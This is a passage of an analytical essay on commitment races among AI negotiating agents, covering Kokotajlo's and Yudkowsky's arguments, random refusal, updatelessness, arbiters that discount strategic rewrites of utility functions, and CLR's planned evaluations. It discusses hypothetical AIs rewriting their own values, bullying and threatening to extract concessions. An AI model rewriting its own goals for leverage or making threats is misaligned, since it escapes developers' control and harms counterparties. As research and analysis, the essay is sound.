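An agent with a utility function in the bargaining-theory sense should work harder for an outcome it prefers when doing so makes that outcome more likely. By that standard, the fitted functions describe how these models answer a certain kind of question, but not what they are trying to achieve. A model that says it prefers no deal to $50 might still take the $50 in a real negotiation. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from a model's choices describe its later actions much better than the preferences it states. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that even choice-based tests give results that vary with the prompt, the subject and the model version. It recommends using these tests to diagnose a system's behaviour, not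 as evidence of a stable utility function.

An arbiter with both versions of a model may therefore do better to compare how they bargain than to estimate their utility functions. It could run both through the same few hundred negotiations, vary the wording, and record the lowest share each accepts. If the earlier version usually settles for $50 and the later one holds out for $80, the arbiter has measured the change that matters.

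Oesterheld and colleagues compared responses in a similar way in their experiment on surrogate goals. They also considered making agents less willing to give in to ordinary threats, which would encourage threateners to target the surrogate goal. But they warned that this could backfire if a threatener ignored the surrogate goal, which an opponent that discounted it would do. Their experiment had no such opponent, and no arbiter that chose between the old and new goals.

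None of these experiments tests discounting itself, and it is unclear whether anyone has. In a direct test, developers could retrain negotiating agents before the agents face an arbiter whose records are incomplete. Researchers could then measure how often the arbiter discounts the wrong agents, and whether developers who know the rule still train their agents to hold out for $80.

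## Commitment races and the timing of the rule

Discounting deters an agent only if the agent expects it before deciding whether to rewrite itself. But agents have a reason to commit quickly, since the first to commit to the $80 demand can get it. Kokotajlo describes the consequences in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019).

### Bullies and cowards

The argument is about agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Kokotajlo calls them consequentialists, but he uses the word more narrowly than most philosophers do, because these agents disregard how their present options arose. If someone has maliciously arranged things so that paying is their best remaining option, they pay.

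Kokotajlo describes consequentialist agents as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Concern for their reputation usually makes them less willing to give in. For example, a consequentialist won't hand over its lunch money to a school bully if paying once would invite more bullying. But it does better by giving in when the stakes are high enough or its reputation matters little enough.

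An agent surrounded by cowards therefore gains by committing itself first. For Kokotajlo, "first" depends on what each agent knows when it chooses, not on clock time. If B learns of A's $80 demand before settling its own policy, B concedes, even if A made the demand only a minute ago. But A gains nothing from the demand if B bound itself to refuse before learning of it, even if A had adopted the demand years earlier.

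Each agent wants to learn more before binding itself, but it also wants others to learn about its commitment before they make their own. Kokotajlo expects the second motive to make agents commit much sooner than they otherwise should, while they still know little. An AI may therefore make a stupid commitment before it is advanced, which is his answer to the objection that an advanced AI would never make one.

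In his example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

The two standards can be quite close. With the risk-averse B described at the start, the Nash solution gives A $66.67, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about $61.80 and B about $38.20. If A insists on its Nash share and B on its Kalai-Smorodinsky share, their claims exceed the $100 by less than $5, but both get nothing, even before either starts punishing the other.

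Kokotajlo argues that the relative rarity of threats and damaging fights among people today may not carry over to AIs, because an AI can make a devastating commitment just by altering its code and can more easily convince others that it has done so. Others may also find it harder to retaliate against an AI, and concern for its reputation may restrain it less. He describes a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks how badly this would have gone if she could have bound herself to do it. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, but by September 2020 he considered them one of the most important things to think about.

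Discounting depends on history, which consequentialist agents ignore. To discount A's rewrite, B has to care how A came to want $80, even though the rewrite is already done and B could get $20 by conceding. A consequentialist B takes the $20. A consequentialist arbiter that can only advise would recommend the 80/20 split, because A will refuse an even one. An arbiter can adopt the discounting rule for its consequences, but it must then follow the rule even when breaking it would lead to a better result.

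### Refusing just often enough

Yudkowsky replied that commitment races happen only between agents that act like idiots when they meet someone who seems committed. His remedy is the procedure Shlomi described, in which B accepts a greedy offer just rarely enough that the other side expects to do worse with it than with a fair one. B's response doesn't depend on when or why the other side committed itself.

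In Yudkowsky's fiction about dath ilan, older children teach the method to younger ones who are dividing 12 sweets. They stress that refusing an unequal offer isn't retaliation. A 7/5 offer may be an honest mistake about what is fair, so the child offered 5 refuses it only often enough to make it unprofitable.

The cost depends on how greedy the demand is:

| A's demand | B accepts slightly less often than | Encounters that end with nothing, at least | B's average, at most |
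|---|---|---|---|
| $51 | 98.0% | 2.0% | $48.04 |
| $60 | 83.3% | 16.7% | $33.33 |
| $80 | 62.5% | 37.5% | $12.50 |
| $99 | 50.5% | 49.5% | $0.51 |

The method works best on small disagreements. When A claimed its Nash share of $66.67 and B thought $61.80 was fair, rigid commitments left both with nothing. If B randomizes instead, it accepts just under 92.7 per cent of the time, so the deal fails in just over 7 per cent of encounters.

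B's refusal also has to be final. Suppose A opens with $80 and, when B refuses, offers an even split that B accepts. A then averages about $68.75, so it gains by opening greedily. B can prevent this by turning down later offers as well, or by bargaining until A reaches its last offer and randomizing only then. If B turns down later offers, it sometimes loses a good deal, because A may have an honest reason to improve its offer, such as new information about what the goods are worth.

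B needs a standard of fairness that A can't change by rewriting itself. An equal split of the cash works in the $100 game, and B can apply it without knowing A's history.

B also needs a rough idea of A's original attitude to risk. An acceptance rate of five eighths cancels the gain for an agent that valued money linearly. If A's original utility was the square root of its dollars, B could accept up to 79 per cent of the time without making the demand profitable. If it was the square of its dollars, so that A enjoyed gambling, B would have to accept less than about 39 per cent of the time. B can still guess A's attitude to risk much more easily than an arbiter can get the logs needed to prove a strategic rewrite.

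Discounting needs more information than random refusal, but it spares more innocent agents. In the earlier example, 100 agents demand $80. Of these, 40 rewrote themselves to do so, and the other 60 are innocent because they always had that demand. Random refusal ends about 38 of their negotiations with nothing, including 22 or 23 with innocent agents. An advisory arbiter using the lenient test described earlier ends 23, only three of them with innocent agents. If deterrence works and only the 60 innocent agents are left, random refusal still ends 22 or 23 negotiations with nothing, while the arbiter ends three.

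An opponent with some evidence about A's past could combine the methods by refusing more often when the history looks suspicious. This would still deter rewriting if the opponent refused rewritten agents more than three times in eight.

### Whether advanced agents would escape

Kokotajlo accepted most of Yudkowsky's reply. An agent that turns down $20 because taking it would reward the demand isn't a consequentialist in his sense, and he expects agents that deserve to be called rational to handle such cases well. He was less confident about the AIs that people will actually build. Experts asked for a theory of rationality would probably supply one that tells an agent to make the best response to whatever others do. An AI could also pick up this approach from its surroundings. The approach works well in many situations, so the AI might keep it until it could modify itself, and by then it might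 already be in a commitment race.

In later comments he was more hopeful, although the problem remained one of his main priorities. Bullying is worthwhile only if most of the agents a bully meets are cowards. If many of them have defences against exploitation, the bully wastes resources and gets into fights, and the others may unite against it.

Another participant in the discussion, who had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009, doubted that a good solution exists even in theory. Yudkowsky had said what he would do in one game, but the participant didn't know how to generalize his reasoning into a decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic problem he didn't know how to resolve. He said he had been describing properties that a solution must have, without deriving them from first principles.

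Other critics pointed out that an opponent could use Yudkowsky's reasoning against him. A could adopt a policy of inspecting B's idea of fairness and punishing B more severely the further that idea falls short of giving A $80. If B responds to incentives, it would then come to treat $80 as A's fair share.

Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently smart agents won't compete to be the more sophisticated player, and that he would refuse an opponent stupid enough to try. The critics replied that refusing costs both sides money. They also saw no reason to expect all advanced agents to share his view of which policies deserve refusal. They argued that an agent that initially expected most others to adjust to it had a reason to be stubborn, even if it later met one that wouldn't. I find the critics more persuasive here, because Yudkowsky's method limits the damage from such a meeting but doesn't guarantee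 that both sides will use it.

### Choosing a policy before learning the facts

Some people expect advanced agents to avoid commitment races by being updateless. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best before it learns certain facts, and sticks to it afterwards. In a standard example, someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $100. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average. An updateless agent therefore pays even after the coin lands heads, when paying just costs it $100.

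Such an agent can also keep refusing greedy demands after it learns that the other side won't back down. But Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, so agents have a strong incentive to do it as soon as possible. A few years before writing his post, he resolved to be updateless himself, and he is now glad that he couldn't actually commit to it.

The danger comes from acting on early beliefs. Suppose A believes, before learning anything about B, that opponents concede to an $80 demand 70 per cent of the time. A therefore expects the demand to yield $56 on average and adopts it. If B starts with the same belief and adopts the same demand, neither will reconsider when they meet, and both get nothing. An agent that checked its opponent's position before committing could have conceded and taken $20. But if others know that an agent always checks first, they can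 all hold it to $20.

An agent that learns everything and then decides which facts to act on can still be influenced by others, because that decision depends on what it has learned. Just thinking about what an opponent is likely to do can have the same effect as seeing it. Kokotajlo suggests that a cautious agent could put off thinking about what hostile agents might commit to until it has a better theory of bargaining. Agents may also find that some kinds of information are usually safe to learn, but whether they are patient enough to discover this depends on their initial beliefs.

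B could also deliberately avoid inspecting A's utility function. In the game of chicken, a driver can wear a blindfold to counter an opponent who throws away the steering wheel. A likewise has no reason to rewrite its utility function if it expects B not to look. But if A wrongly expects B to look and rewrites its function, B will offer $50 and A will refuse it.

In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* was much more optimistic about artificial superintelligence (ASI). It argued that agents don't need to hurry, because each can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before reading the other's commitment. It said both should choose a moderate claim and attach a penalty that applies if the claims overlap.

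In the post's example, each side claims 51 per cent of a pie. Each destroys anything the other takes beyond 49 per cent, plus another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point its own falls below 51. Both end up with 47 per cent, so together they lose 6 per cent of the pie. The extra penalty discourages large claims. Without it, an agent could claim 70 per cent in the hope that the other wanted only 30 and, if it was wrong, do no worse than with a modest claim.

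The losses grow quickly as the claims increase. Under the same rule, two claims of 60 per cent leave each side with 20 per cent, and two claims of two thirds or more leave both with nothing. The method limits the losses from small disagreements about fairness, but two agents that each demand $80 still get nothing.

Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment and yield to any opponent that had made itself immovable before learning about the exception. This seems to have no downside, because the exception can't encourage an opponent that doesn't know about it to become immovable. But if agents add such exceptions, opponents that make themselves immovable without knowing about them will benefit. The author still thought the method might keep a small overlap from escalating into disaster.

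One reader's reply to the post comes very close to the argument for discounting. The reader argued that refusing an unfair demand punishes the earlier decision to be unfair. If an agent turns itself into a rock with a demand painted on it, the refusal is directed at the agent that chose to become a rock, so it doesn't matter that the rock can't respond. Hiding the rock's origin would work only for a while, because if most rocks with demands painted on them turned out to be former negotiators, others would start to suspect every such rock. The post's author thought this might be right but had trouble seeing how a refusal could influence a simpler agent that couldn't have predicted it.

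### How a discount rule can move the race

Discounting has the same limitation. Suppose A rewrites itself to demand $80 before anyone has thought of discounting, and B later binds itself to the rule. B offers $50, A refuses, and both get nothing. B committed itself to a standard of fairness without knowing what A had already done, the mistake Kokotajlo warns about. A binding arbiter could still impose the $50 award, but too late to deter A from rewriting itself.

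Exempting earlier rewrites would create a new race. If a regulator announced in June that arbiters would discount changes made from the following January, every agent would have six months to give itself an $80 demand. Applying the rule to old rewrites as well removes this rush, and may even deter agents that only suspect a rule is coming. If the rule will be advisory and opponents will stand by it, an agent has no reason to rewrite itself once it thinks the rule is more than 37.5 per cent likely. However, arbiters would also discount the rewrites of agents that had no warning.

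Discounting can also shift the race from agents to their developers. If an arbiter goes back to an agent's original utility function, developers gain by building the $80 demand into it. If two developers both do this, their agents get nothing when they meet, so the developers are now playing the game of chicken that the agents would have played. Shlomi's rule for successors addresses this by having the arbiter look at what the developer wanted. If the developer is a person, the race may well stop there, because people can't easily edit their own wants. A company can change its aims more easily, for example by hiring managers with different incentives.

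Even careful arbiters can deadlock if they define strategic rewriting differently. Suppose A learned from experience to refuse shares below $80 and would have done so even in secret. A's arbiter uses the audience test, so it counts this change and awards A $80. B's arbiter uses the benefit test, so it discounts the change and awards each side $50. If both parties have bound themselves to follow their own arbiters, their claims total $130 and neither can give way. Like Kokotajlo's AIs, each is only resisting a demand that is unfair by its own standard.

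The arbiters could also agree on which changes were strategic but go back to different earlier versions of A. If one awards A $60 and the other awards it $50, the claims exceed the pot by only $10, but the parties still get nothing.

Random refusal is a useful fallback here because it would save most of the deals that rigid rulings would have destroyed. A safe Pareto improvement could also make the remaining breakdowns less harmful without requiring the arbiters to agree on a definition.

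### Announcing the rule before the agents exist

A third party could avoid several of these problems by announcing a single rule before anyone builds the agents. There would be no old rewrites to exempt, and no agent could pressure the arbiter with a commitment it had already made. Developers wouldn't yet know whose agents would be stronger bargainers, so they might agree more easily on a neutral definition. If the rule covered everyone, two arbiters couldn't deadlock over competing definitions.

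Human institutions offer some support for this approach. Kokotajlo points out that most people would probably pay a ransom for a kidnapped relative, but kidnapping isn't a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it. Potential victims didn't need to become people who refuse to pay. An arbiter that holds the money can likewise protect a B that would have conceded.

Publishing the rule early only works if agents learn about it before deciding how to bargain, because "first" depends on what each agent knows. An agent that learns of the rule only when negotiations begin may already have rewritten its utility function. Developers could include the rule in training material, along with evidence that arbiters follow it.

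The main argument against an early rule is that it can be as rash as an agent's early commitment, because its drafters know little about the agents it will govern. If they were thinking only of hard bargainers, they might tell arbiters to ignore every strategic change to a utility function. This would also disable surrogate goals and break up harmless mergers.

The drafters could leave the rule open to amendment, but agents might then rewrite themselves hoping that a later version would count the change. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a similar difficulty with revocable commitments. An agent could promise to drop its demand if it found the other side's demand incompatible. But others might exploit this by making high demands, so the agent may prefer to make its own demand unconditional.

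A narrower rule would reduce the risk. The drafters could decide in advance only that arbiters will apply the combined test of motive and entitlement, and leave other cases open. They could also provide that any later decision to count a kind of change applies only to changes made after it, so that an agent would gain nothing by rewriting itself early.

The rule also has to cover most of an agent's negotiations. If a binding arbiter awards agent A $50 in some negotiations and opponents concede $80 in the others, A still profits from rewriting itself. Rival third parties might race to announce their own rules, and a company that already has stubborn agents might propose a lenient one. Any body strong enough to enforce a rule on every AI could also use that power to make its own demands.

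The case for announcing the rule early is therefore strongest where an institution with limited reach already controls what the parties are dividing. For example, a marketplace that holds buyers' payments could announce a rule that covers only its own transactions before it admits any AI negotiators. It wouldn't need power over agents that trade elsewhere, although it couldn't remove their reasons to rewrite themselves.

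### Testing whether models commit too early

CLR's April 2026 agenda includes plans to test how readily AI models make rash commitments. DiGiovanni counts changes to an agent's values as commitments, so the topic includes strategic rewriting of utility functions. He describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out.

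CLR is mainly concerned about commitments that would prevent agents from using safe Pareto improvements later. Some of the planned tests check whether a model makes or recommends such a commitment, including when a user asks for one, and whether it overlooks a safe Pareto improvement that would clearly help. Others check for mistakes in reasoning, such as misjudging the other side's incentives or treating a question as settled when experts still dispute it.

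The planned test closest to Kokotajlo's worry gives a model a high-stakes decision and enough time and tools to investigate it. The researchers will check whether the model commits without investigating the alternatives. They plan to start with simple demonstrations in conversation, then study negotiations in which models delegate to other agents, and eventually use more elaborate simulations. They also want to see whether models do better when given explanatory material.

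Researchers could adapt these tests to study the timing of a discount rule. They could tell some models at the start that an arbiter will ignore any change of values made to gain an advantage, and tell others only after they have had a chance to lock in a demand. If the first group locked in fewer demands for 60 per cent, the difference would show how much an early announcement helps.

DiGiovanni thinks clear failures may turn up in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and he isn't sure how well evidence from current models will apply to future ones. CLR also warns that attempts to prevent rash commitments could make models delay useful ones too long. Surrogate goals may be one such commitment, because they arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

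Few results have appeared since. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief report on initial tests of whether models will make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements, but it gives no figures and says that very limited staff capacity is holding the work back. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) is a guide for continuing the work, and includes a rough account of which behaviour is unambiguously bad. The agenda's evidence on how well models reason about safe Pareto improvements is so far anecdotal. DiGiovanni and his colleagues found that current models mostly reasoned poorly about them, even when given substantial background.
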